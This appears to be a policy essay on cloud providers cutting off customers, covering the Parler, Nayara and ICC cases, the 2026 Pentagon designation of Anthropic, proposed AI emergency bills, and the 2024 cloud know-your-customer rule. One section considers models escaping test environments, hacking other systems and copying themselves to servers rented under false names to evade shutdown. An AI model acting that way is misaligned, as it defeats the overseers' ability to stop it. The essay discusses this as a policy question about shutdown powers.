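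## Parler and Nayara Energy: two sudden suspensions that went to court

Israel reportedly got a contract that forbids suspension, but few customers can. Other customers can still ask a court to order the provider to restore service. Parler, an American social network, tried this in January 2021 after AWS suspended it for breaking the acceptable use policy. Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, tried it in July 2025 after Microsoft suspended it because of European sanctions. Parler lost and stayed offline for about five weeks. Nayara got its services back two days after the court took up its case, before any ruling.

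### How AWS cut off Parler

Parler hosted short public posts, much like Twitter, and its policy was to remove as few of them as possible. It had rented servers from AWS since June 2018 and claimed 15 million accounts. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) contains both sides' accounts of what led to the suspension. AWS said it received reports around the time of the 2020 presidential election that Parler was failing to deal with posts encouraging violence, and that it raised the problem with Parler repeatedly in the weeks before the suspension. Parler's chief executive, John Matze, said AWS had given the impression that it wanted to expand the business relationship.

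On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. Two days later Twitter and Facebook banned Trump, and people rushed to Parler, which reported a 355% rise in installations of its app. On 9 January AWS told Parler by email that it would suspend all services at 11:59 pm the next day, because Parler could not comply with AWS's terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety". Parler went offline on the night of 10 January and sued the next morning. The court held a hearing by video on 14 January, and on 21 January it refused to order AWS to restore service.

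AWS had unusually good evidence because Parler's users had published it. People complained about posts, and AWS could read them as any other visitor could, without inspecting a disk or interpreting a power reading. AWS gave the court examples, and Parler did not deny that they broke the policy. Parler also admitted to a backlog of some 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence, and blamed the backlog on the surge of new users.

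In the Unit 8200 case, Microsoft's reviewers relied on little more than invoices and emails. Most AI work resembles that case more than Parler's. Training a model produces nothing the public can see, although a company running a public chatbot on rented servers would be almost as open to outside scrutiny as Parler was.

### The 30-day clause that did not help

Parler's most promising argument was that it hadn't been given enough notice. One clause of its agreement with AWS let either side end the contract over a material breach if the other had failed to fix it within 30 days of being told about it. Parler said it was first told that it was in material breach only hours before the cut-off.

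Judge Barbara Rothstein pointed out that the next clause let AWS terminate immediately, with no chance to fix the breach, whenever it had the right to suspend. AWS could suspend if it determined that the customer was in breach, and the customer was in breach if its users' content violated the acceptable use policy, which at the time forbade anything "otherwise objectionable". A few bad posts could therefore justify immediate termination, and the 30-day period protected Parler only if AWS chose to terminate under the clause that included it. AWS insisted that it had suspended the account, not terminated it. Rothstein thought this made no difference to the claim, since the contract allowed either on the same grounds.

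The AWS agreement, as updated in June 2026, is slightly more favorable to customers because it requires a material breach before AWS can suspend on this ground. That requirement would probably not have prevented the suspension of Parler, which had 26,000 suspect posts waiting for review.

Parler's other two claims were weaker. It alleged that AWS had conspired with Twitter to remove a competitor, citing similar posts on Twitter that had gone unpunished. But an Amazon executive swore that the two companies had never discussed Parler, and that AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service, so it had no Twitter posts to take down. Parler also accused AWS of interfering with its business relationships. For that claim, Parler had to show an improper motive or method, and Rothstein found only "the scantest speculation" of either. Parler did not argue that AWS had violated its right to free speech,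 because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies.

The judge also had to weigh the harm to each side. Parler said it faced extinction. Rothstein accepted that such an injury might be irreparable, but noted that Parler had conceded that money could make up for much of it. She firmly rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent content two weeks after the riot.

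The ruling was preliminary, made before the two sides had exchanged evidence, and Rothstein did not dismiss Parler's claims. However, a company whose whole business is offline needs a court order within days. If it won the case two years later, it might get damages, but its users would have left by then.

### Five weeks offline

On the day of the ruling, Parler had only a basic web page that relied on a Russian-owned service, according to *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (Rosenblatt, 2021). The social network returned on 15 February, 35 days after going offline, on servers from SkySilk, a small cloud company in Los Angeles. In March Parler dropped the federal case and filed a new one in a state court.

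Copying files was probably not the main cause of the delay, because AWS had promised in its email to preserve Parler's data so that Parler could move it. Parler needed a host that was both large enough and willing, while other suppliers were also dropping it. Apple and Google had removed its app from their stores, so many people could not easily install it even after the servers were running again.

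AWS's decision therefore kept Parler offline for five weeks while it was growing fastest, but did not put it out of business. In the long run, the decision also did little to change what AWS objected to, because another company went on to host the network. Any improvement in Parler's moderation would have had to come from Parler or its new suppliers.

### Microsoft suspends an oil refiner

Nayara runs a refinery at Vadinar, in the Indian state of Gujarat, that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. It has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of the country's filling stations, according to S&P Global. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49.13% of Nayara. An investment consortium whose owners include a Russian firm, United Capital Partners, owns another 49.13%, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). On 18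 July 2025 the European Union included Nayara in its 18th package of sanctions against Russia.

Microsoft suspended Nayara's services within the next ten days, but the exact date is uncertain. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* gives the date as Monday 28 July. The Delhi High Court issued notice to Microsoft that same day, so Nayara would have had to lose its services, draft a petition and get it before a judge in one day. I think a date in the previous week is more likely.

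Nayara's staff lost access to their Outlook email and Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and messages. Nayara complained that Microsoft was withholding the company's own data as well as software it had paid for. Rediff, an Indian internet company, supplied basic email as a stopgap, but Outlook Business's *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions* says Rediff could not recover the messages and files that Microsoft held.

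The refinery kept running at a reduced rate. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the reduction to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions. The sanctions seem to have hurt Nayara more by disrupting its shipping than by disrupting its email.

Nayara filed its petition under India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, which allows courts to grant temporary relief in contract disputes that would otherwise go to arbitration. On 30 July, two days after the court's notice and just before the hearing, Microsoft restored the services. Nayara then withdrew its petition. According to WorldECR (2025), the court left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred and told Microsoft to address any further concerns. Nayara said the court had disposed of the petition in its favour,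 but no judge decided whether the suspension had been lawful, so the case set no precedent for other customers.

### Three legal systems, and no explanation

EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU, and other companies for any business they do there. They do not normally govern a sale between two Indian companies in India, and Nayara's dispute was with Microsoft's Indian subsidiary. Microsoft itself is American, but the United States had not put Nayara on its sanctions list. India's government says it does not recognise sanctions that other countries impose unilaterally, so an Indian judge would probably have looked first at the contract. Nayara argued that its licences were valid, that it was registered in India, and that Microsoft should have given notice.

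On these facts, none of the three legal systems clearly required Microsoft to cut Nayara off. But Microsoft has subsidiaries, staff and data centres in the EU, and if any of them helped to provide the service, European law could have applied to them. A cautious lawyer might well advise suspending the service first and investigating afterwards. Critics call this overcompliance, which means doing more than the sanctions require. Companies are tempted to do it because wrongly serving a sanctioned customer may bring heavy penalties, while wrongly refusing service usually brings only complaints from the customer.

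Microsoft never said publicly which rule it thought it was following or which of its companies was at risk. It also did not explain how, with the EU's sanctions list unchanged, it could lawfully restore on 30 July the services it had felt obliged to suspend a few days before. It said only that it was committed to its customers and was discussing continuity of service with the EU. Perhaps European officials had reassured it, or its lawyers had found that no European subsidiary was involved. The timing suggests that the approaching hearing influenced the decision. Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, and Microsoft's quick reversal makes that complaint more believable.

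A Delhi judge could have done much less for Nayara if the United States had sanctioned it. In October 2025 the US government blocked Rosneft, which owns 49.13% of Nayara. Under US rules, such a block automatically extends to any company in which blocked owners hold at least 50%. Had Rosneft held 50%, Microsoft would have needed a licence from the US Treasury to keep serving Nayara, whatever an Indian court ordered.

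### The prosecutor's mailbox

In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, after the court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. American companies could no longer provide services to Khan. Anyone who did so risked up to 20 years in prison or a fine of $1 million, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the news site Justice Info. *Artificial Sanctions*, published on Opinio Juris that same month, warned that Microsoft, a key supplier to the court, might face penalties for continuing to work with it.

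In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and had moved to the Swiss service Proton Mail. Brad Smith of Microsoft told reporters in June that none of the company's actions amounted to ending its service to the court. Microsoft told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official".

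The two accounts are compatible because the court is Microsoft's customer and Khan was one user among many, so somebody could disable his mailbox while leaving everyone else's running. Microsoft worded its statement so that it does not identify who disabled the mailbox.

Microsoft's later explanations have not settled who suspended Khan's account. Satariano and Smialek (2025) wrote in the New York Times that Microsoft had suspended it, and that the company said it had decided to do so in consultation with the court. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that it was "the ICC's decision to terminate", not Microsoft's. The transcript in the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) shows that when one MP replied that Khan was cut off "because you did that", Milward answered "We did", then added that the court can switch its own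 users on and off. Microsoft later apologised to the committee and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a summary of an article in The Register. The company went back to saying that it had been in contact with the court and had never suspended services to it.

It may not matter much who disabled the account, because Khan lost access to it either way. If the court did it, it presumably knew that Microsoft could not lawfully keep serving him. Microsoft could fairly say that disabling the account was the narrowest cut-off available and that it protected everyone else at the court.

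### What Microsoft promised Europe

Microsoft had tried to reassure its European customers before the story about Khan broke. On 30 April 2025 it promised to contest any government order "to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe" by every legal means, including in court. It said it would write this promise into all its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. If a court still required it to suspend services, European partners would take over, using copies of its code that it would keep in Switzerland.

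Microsoft's promise is serious, and a contract makes it harder to abandon. But it was designed for an order to shut down Microsoft's cloud across Europe, and none of the disputes so far has involved one. Khan's case involved a sanction on one person. Nayara is in India, and no government is known to have ordered Microsoft to suspend it. The promise as Microsoft announced it covers contracts with national governments and the Commission, so it doesn't cover the ICC, which is an international organisation. It also wouldn't prevent Microsoft from suspending a customer under its own policies.

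Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, worried instead that the Trump administration might ignore the courts. A more ordinary problem is delay, because a company must normally obey a sanctions order while challenging it, unless a judge puts the order on hold. Parler waited ten days for a preliminary ruling, which was fast. The Swiss copies might help with a longer interruption, but a partner would also need people who could run the system and keep it secure without Microsoft's engineers.

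Milward told the MPs in February 2026 that Microsoft was willing to defend its government customers in US courts "all the way to the extreme end", and that Britain could join the new European governance arrangements if it wished. He also argued, probably correctly, that a company that started "willingly cutting off" customers would not stay in business for long, but this did not answer the MPs' question about orders that Microsoft could not refuse.

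### The ICC tries to leave

On 31 October 2025 the ICC confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that Germany's interior ministry founded. The court's prosecutors also rely on other US companies. They manage evidence with RelativityOne, a cloud service from a Chicago company, under a five-year contract signed in 2022, and store evidence with a Boston firm. In early 2026 the court was still using Microsoft. In September 2026 the Russian trade publication CNews reported in *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026) that the court had decided to stop using all systems from companies under US jurisdiction.

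Choosing European suppliers did not solve the problem. Ten days later, the CNews article *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, had given up its contracts with the International Criminal Court for fear of US sanctions. A Dutch company doesn't have to follow every American rule, but the United States can sanction companies that help those on its sanctions list. A small supplier might not survive losing its bank or its American software.

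On 9 October 2026 the United States added the whole International Criminal Court to its sanctions list. OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, announced this in *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026), along with a licence for certain transactions involving "Telecommunications and Enterprise Software". The Russian state agency Sputnik, citing the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, reported in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026) that American companies could keep supplying and maintaining the court's enterprise software, and that the licence had no end date.

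Other reports say the court has lost Microsoft's services. Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026) reported this two weeks before the sanctions, but its source was the Russian agency TASS, quoting a single defence lawyer. In November, *Tutkijat* (2026), in the Finnish newspaper Demokraatti, reported that the sanctions were blocking services from Microsoft. The licence is better evidence of what is legal, but it does not oblige Microsoft to keep serving the court, so the company could have withdrawn out of caution. If Microsoft is still serving the court, the court's software now depends on a licence that the US Treasury can revoke.

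The Dutch government is building an open-source workplace for its civil servants, and the German-language article *Wenn Microsoft das Postfach sperrt* (2026) names the loss of Khan's mailbox as one of the reasons. In December 2025, Dutch ministers told parliament that they were talking to the court's suppliers to prevent overcompliance. These talks are cheaper than replacing the suppliers and may do more good in the short run.

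### Why Nayara's suspension was so short

Contract wording decided Parler's case but probably doesn't explain Nayara's success. Cloud contracts usually let the provider suspend a customer who exposes it to legal liability, as AWS's standard agreement does. If Microsoft's agreement with Nayara had a similar clause, Nayara might also have lost a claim based on the contract.

Nayara's main advantage was probably that it could sue in India. It petitioned a court in the country's capital against a Microsoft subsidiary with staff and a large business in India, over European sanctions that India does not accept. Parler sued in Seattle, Amazon's home city, and no other government supported it. Khan's employer, the International Criminal Court, had the support of its European host country, but the sanctions and Microsoft were both American. A cut-off seems most likely to last when the government that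 wants it has power over the provider and the customer can't turn to a court with comparable power.

Harm to outsiders was also a reason to restore Nayara's service but a reason not to restore Parler's. Millions of Indian motorists buy fuel from Nayara, so a judge would have had good reason to keep its systems running during the case. Microsoft must have known this before the hearing. Parler's users were threatening people, and Rothstein counted the risk to those people against restoring service. She had the posts in front of her, whereas a judge weighing a provider's suspicion about an encrypted workload would find the danger much harder to assess and might give more weight to the customer's losses.

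How quickly a customer can move depends on what it has lost. Nayara replaced its email within days but could not replace its archive, so it needed Microsoft to restore access. Parler needed a new host for an entire social network and took five weeks to find one. The ICC had had since early 2025 to prepare but still had not finished when the sanctions arrived. Unit 8200 reportedly copied its data before Microsoft acted. A customer that keeps a recent copy of its data on another company's servers can survive a suspension that would otherwise cripple it, whether it is a hospital or a customer the provider has good reason to stop.

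## The 2026 order against Anthropic and what it would take to cut off an AI developer

In early 2026 the US defence department tried to remove Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, from its supply chain. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth first announced a ban so broad that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell to the military, would have had to stop renting servers to Anthropic. The formal orders that followed were much narrower, and Anthropic kept its access to the servers. This is probably the closest the US government has publicly come to making the big cloud providers drop a leading AI developer.

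### From a contract term to a blacklist

Anthropic's terms for national security customers prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on a later court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

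President Trump and Hegseth then announced their response on social media. On 3 March Hegseth signed a formal determination that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in its brief that it received notice of the designation on 4 March but did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, after it had sued.

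### What the ban would have meant for the three providers

The law firm A&O Shearman distinguishes four government actions: a directive from Trump, a directive from Hegseth, and two designations under different procurement laws. As announced, Hegseth's directive was the broadest and barred any company doing business with the military from doing any commercial business with Anthropic.

To keep their military work, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have had to stop renting servers to Anthropic, stop reselling Claude, and perhaps sell their shares in the company. That work included a cloud contract they have shared with Oracle since 2022, worth up to $9 billion in total. Either choice would have been very expensive. Anthropic had promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft alone, more than three times the maximum value of the shared contract, though the military also buys a lot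 of other software from Microsoft.

The designations formally covered much less. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the label stops defence contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. Amazon would therefore have to keep Claude out of the systems it runs for the department, but it could still train Claude for Anthropic in the same data centre. Both laws concern what the government buys, and neither gives the defence secretary general power to decide which companies a contractor may rent servers to.

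All three providers read the order narrowly. In early March Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that Claude could remain available through products such as Microsoft 365 and GitHub to every customer except the department. Google and Amazon also said they would keep offering Claude for work unrelated to defence. Microsoft also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. None of the three announced any restriction on the servers Anthropic rents.

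Companies with fewer lawyers may react differently. After a ruling for the government in September, attorneys at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Critics saw the same overcompliance in Microsoft's suspension of Nayara. An official who announces a broad ban may get some of its effect from nervous companies even if the formal order is narrow.

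### Two courts disagree

Anthropic filed both its lawsuits on 9 March. The one in a federal district court in California covered the two directives and one designation, and the one in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, covered the other designation.

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, and in August the court ruled against the government again. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reported that the court called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was likely to appeal.

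The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a conflict, and on 8 April it refused to pause the second designation. At a later hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that Hegseth had to try less intrusive measures first, and that a department can decline to buy a product it dislikes, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk.

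The wording of the two laws may explain part of the disagreement. The law in the California case concerns sabotage or manipulation by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case refers to "any person", a term that can more easily include an American company in a contract dispute.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court rehears the case, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Anthropic's other business, including its cloud rentals, remains lawful.

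### Five obstacles to cutting off Anthropic

Amazon could stop Anthropic's servers within minutes through its control plane. The obstacles are mostly commercial, starting with all three providers' investments in Anthropic. The table lists sums that the companies announced or disclosed up to April 2026, and later deals may have raised them.

| Provider | Investment in Anthropic | Anthropic's purchases from the provider |
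|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $8 billion by 2024; $5 billion more in April 2026, and up to a further $20 billion | More than $100 billion over ten years |
| Google | More than $3 billion by early 2025, for about 14%; $10 billion more in April 2026, and up to a further $30 billion | Up to a million AI chips, worth tens of billions of dollars |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion | $30 billion |

A provider that cut Anthropic off would reduce the value of its own shares in Anthropic. This makes it much less likely to cut Anthropic off voluntarily on suspicion, though it could still obey a legal order. As an investor, it also has reason to interpret ambiguous evidence of danger in Anthropic's favor.

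The purchase commitments make it more expensive for a provider to cut Anthropic off. Amazon has built a cluster in Indiana with about 500,000 of its own AI chips for Anthropic's use, and would need another customer for it. A customer spending $10 billion a year negotiates its own terms, and the companies have not published theirs. If those terms restrict suspension, as Israel's reportedly do in Project Nimbus, a provider that suspended service on its own judgment could face a very large claim for damages.

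Many other businesses depend on Claude. Microsoft uses it in its office software and programming tools, and Amazon and Google sell access to it through their own platforms. Stopping every copy would disrupt companies and public bodies that have never dealt with Anthropic directly. A provider could limit the damage by stopping only the cluster that trains new models and letting customers keep using the existing ones. That would be enough only if the danger came from an unreleased model.

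Anthropic also keeps copies of its models on all three clouds, so one provider acting alone would achieve little. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits a second can copy in under three minutes. One copy needs only a few servers to run, though serving millions of people takes thousands of chips. An order to stop a model would have to reach every provider at about the same time, with no warning to a developer that might resist.

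Finally, some developers don't need a cloud provider. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build data centres in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company. A power over cloud providers would cover those sites only if the law counted Fluidstack as a cloud provider. Google is both a provider and a developer, so an order to cut off its Gemini models would require Google to stop serving its own models.

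### Stopping a dangerous model

Hegseth acted because Anthropic would not relax its restrictions on Claude, which his department wanted to use for more purposes. Someone ordering a cut-off for safety reasons would instead want the model to stop running, whoever was using it.

The two kinds of order need different evidence. A provider can obey a ban on doing business with Anthropic by looking up a name in its customer list. To obey a safety order, it would need to know which model is dangerous and where it runs. Telemetry may reveal that a customer is training a model, but not whether the model is safe. Evidence about safety would have to come from the developer, from people testing the model, or from harm that had already happened.

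The department allowed itself up to 180 days to remove a product it had called a significant risk. That may be reasonable for software that staff use every day, but it would be too slow to stop a model that was attacking computer networks.

### Who could order a safety cut-off now

No federal law plainly allows an official to order a cloud provider to stop serving an American AI developer because its model is dangerous. Procurement laws govern government purchases. The main sanctions law, which was used to cut off Karim Khan at the International Criminal Court, deals with foreign threats and foreign interests in property, so it is poorly suited to use against an American company. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct scarce goods and services towards national defence. A determined administration might try to use that power to take computing away from a developer, but Congress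 wrote the act to secure supplies, and a court might well object.

A court could issue an injunction in a suitable case, and a provider could act under its contract with the customer. The government's formal arrangements for testing models are weak. The law firm King & Spalding describes Executive Order 14409 as a voluntary framework, under which companies may submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. In practice, the administration may have more influence than these arrangements suggest. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

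### Whom the December 2026 bills would bind

Three major bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. All three appear to place duties on developers, and none appears to give the government explicit power to make a cloud provider cut off a developer.

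The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strongest proposal. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Its sponsors promise "targeted emergency authority" for a "serious and immediate danger" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

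One provision could involve cloud providers indirectly. Under it, the regulator could limit developers' "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the easiest of those inputs to measure, and a provider's billing records would be the obvious way to check whether a developer had stayed within its limit. If it hadn't, the developer would be breaking the law, not the provider.

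Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a developer could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The original version, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), defined deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Amazon arguably does that when it sells access to Claude on its own platform, but not when it rents Anthropic a bare server. If the revised bill keeps this definition, an order to suspend a model's deployment might cover the copies that providers resell, but it would not oblige them to shut down the servers they rent to the developer.

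An earlier proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, would also leave it to developers to shut down their own models. Tom's Hardware reported that the bill would require developers of the most powerful models to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it when a model causes catastrophic harm, and developers that refused would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill uses cloud prices only to define which models it covers, namely those whose training would cost more than $100 million at those prices.

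### Should the power reach cloud providers?

A developer might ignore an order. A company with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in about $82 million a day, so it could pay a fine of $20 million a day and keep running the model while it fought the case. A provider that controls the building and the power supply could stop the model whether or not the developer agreed.

The developer might also be unable to obey. Jacobs said that companies' models already "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". If a model copied itself to servers rented under a false name, the developer might not be able to shut it down there, but the provider could. This seems to me the best reason to include providers, because no duty on developers can replace that ability. But the provider would first have to find the copy, and it has little ability to recognise one from outside.

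The main argument against the power is that an administration could use it to punish a company it dislikes. The Anthropic dispute gives grounds for that worry, because a federal court found that the government had retaliated against the company for its position on how the military should use AI. Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That is a litigant's description, and the ruling concerns only what the government buys. But an official who could also switch off a company's servers would have far more leverage over it in any negotiation.

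Courts might act too slowly to prevent the damage. The D.C. Circuit ruled on whether the determination was lawful 206 days after it was made, even though the court had agreed that the case was urgent. Anthropic survived the wait because it kept its other customers. Without servers, it would have had almost nothing to sell and might have accepted the department's terms within a week.

Developers also have a commercial interest in keeping such powers weak. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. After other safety advocates objected, the company said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

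Congress could reduce the risk of misuse by limiting who can give the order and how long it lasts. It could require written evidence from evaluators outside the official's control, confine each order to a named model or cluster, and make it lapse after a few days unless a judge renewed it. It could also forbid providers from deleting the model, so that a mistaken order could be reversed. These limits would have stopped Hegseth's announced ban, which named a company and cited no dangerous model. Officials and judges would still have to decide under pressure what counts as an emergency.

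Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* adds that the people giving such an order need to know what evidence triggers it and whether the shutdown procedure works. For Anthropic, a realistic test would have to involve three competing providers and the company's own sites. The companies could start with a model that has few users, and check whether every copy stops and how long it takes to restore service.

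## The 2024 US proposal to make cloud providers identify foreign customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft know who Anthropic is, but they know much less about the many customers who sign up online. AWS, for example, requires little more than an email address and a form of payment. An order to cut off a named person or company fails if the target rents servers under another name. On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to make providers verify who their foreign customers are. This is called a know your customer (KYC) rule, after the identity checks banks carry out. The proposal would also have made providers report foreign customers who train large AI models. Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule.

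### From hackers to AI training

The proposal carries out two presidents' orders. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on the foreign customers of American IaaS providers. The order was aimed at foreign hackers, who were renting American servers for an attack, then abandoning them and renting others before investigators could get any records. Some foreign resellers made this easier by not tracking who their customers were.

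President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rules would require providers to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities too.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed a KYC scheme for AI. It would cover only customers whose total computation passed a threshold. They suggested setting the threshold at about the amount used to train GPT-4, which they said had cost an estimated $50 million to train. A provider would track each customer's chip-hours, issue warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached it without completing the checks. The provider would also ask what the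 computing was for and report customers who matched a government list of high-risk features.

Egan and Heim preferred know-your-customer (KYC) checks to a ban on Chinese cloud customers, because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, while an exporter cannot recall a chip it has shipped. They suggested using Trump's 2021 order to require light checks on all customers, with full checks on those above a computing threshold. The 2024 proposal looks somewhat similar, but it would require providers to report large AI customers to the government, not to check their identities more closely. Microsoft had also called for KYC in AI.

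### Which companies the rule would cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) contains the proposed rule and the Commerce Department's reasons for it. It defines infrastructure as a service (IaaS) as any service that supplies processing, storage, networking or similar resources and lets customers run software they choose. That includes free trials, virtual machines and bare-metal servers. Commerce also meant to cover content delivery networks such as Akamai's. A customer who only sends questions to a hosted AI model is probably outside the definition, because the provider has chosen the software.

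The duties would apply to any American company or person selling such a service, including resellers. A foreign subsidiary of an American provider would not count as a provider. Commenters had asked for this exclusion, arguing that Trump's order did not cover foreign subsidiaries. The exclusion could leave a large gap, since the big providers often sign contracts with overseas customers through local subsidiaries. Commerce might have treated a subsidiary that resells its parent's service as a foreign reseller, which would bring it back under the rule, but the text is unclear on this.

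### Names, owners and proof

Each provider would have to write a customer identification programme, a document setting out how it collects, verifies and stores information about customers. Commerce would let providers fit the programme to their size, services and risks, so a company renting out cheap web servers could run lighter checks than one renting out AI clusters. An inspector could use the document to check whether the provider has a procedure and follows it, though the document itself would not identify any customers.

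Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to obtain:

- the customer's name and address, and the places from which it will use the service
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and a telephone number
- the internet addresses from which anyone logs in to the account or administers it, with the date and time (the provider would presumably go on collecting these).

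The proposed checks would establish who a customer is and give some evidence of where they are, but would reveal almost nothing about what they use the servers for. Egan and Heim had recommended asking customers to state their purpose. Commerce did not include this, so a provider would have no stated purpose to compare with the customer's later behaviour.

A company would also have to name its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The proposal counts anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or exercises "substantial control" over it. If five people own 20% each, none meets the ownership test, and the provider would have to work out who is in charge. Commerce asked the public what "substantial control" should mean. This requirement is the most useful part of the proposal against shell companies, but the provider would usually have to start from what the customer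 told it.

The provider would then verify these details until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It could use documents, other methods such as checking a database, or both. Commerce left out national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be unduly burdensome. In its programme, the provider would also have to state when it would refuse an account, what a customer could do while checks were pending, and when it would close an account because it couldn't verify the customer's identity.

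The identity rules would no longer apply to an account once the provider determined that the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. Providers would have to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American, but the exclusion would still give foreign customers a reason to borrow an American identity. Egan and Heim had hoped that a US register of company owners, due to start in January 2024, would help expose shell companies, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

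### Resellers, records and yearly certification

A provider could sell to a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own customer identification programme. The provider would have to give Commerce a copy of the programme within ten days of a request. If it knew that a reseller had failed to correct a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The reseller would hold the final customer's name and ownership details, so the provider might still not know who was using its machines. Police could get the name from the reseller if the reseller was honest and its country cooperated.

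The proposed rule would require providers to keep identity records for two years after an account was closed or last used. By default, AWS shows customers only 90 days of management history. An investigator could still find out a year later who had paid for the account and which internet addresses were used to administer it, but the rule would not make it easier to discover what had run on the server.

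Every year the provider would certify to Commerce that its programme met the rule. It would describe its methods, list its foreign resellers, and state how many customers it had and how many foreign accounts it had failed to verify. For each unverified account, it would give the date it planned to shut the account down. Commerce could inspect the programme or request an audit, but it would not routinely receive a list of customers.

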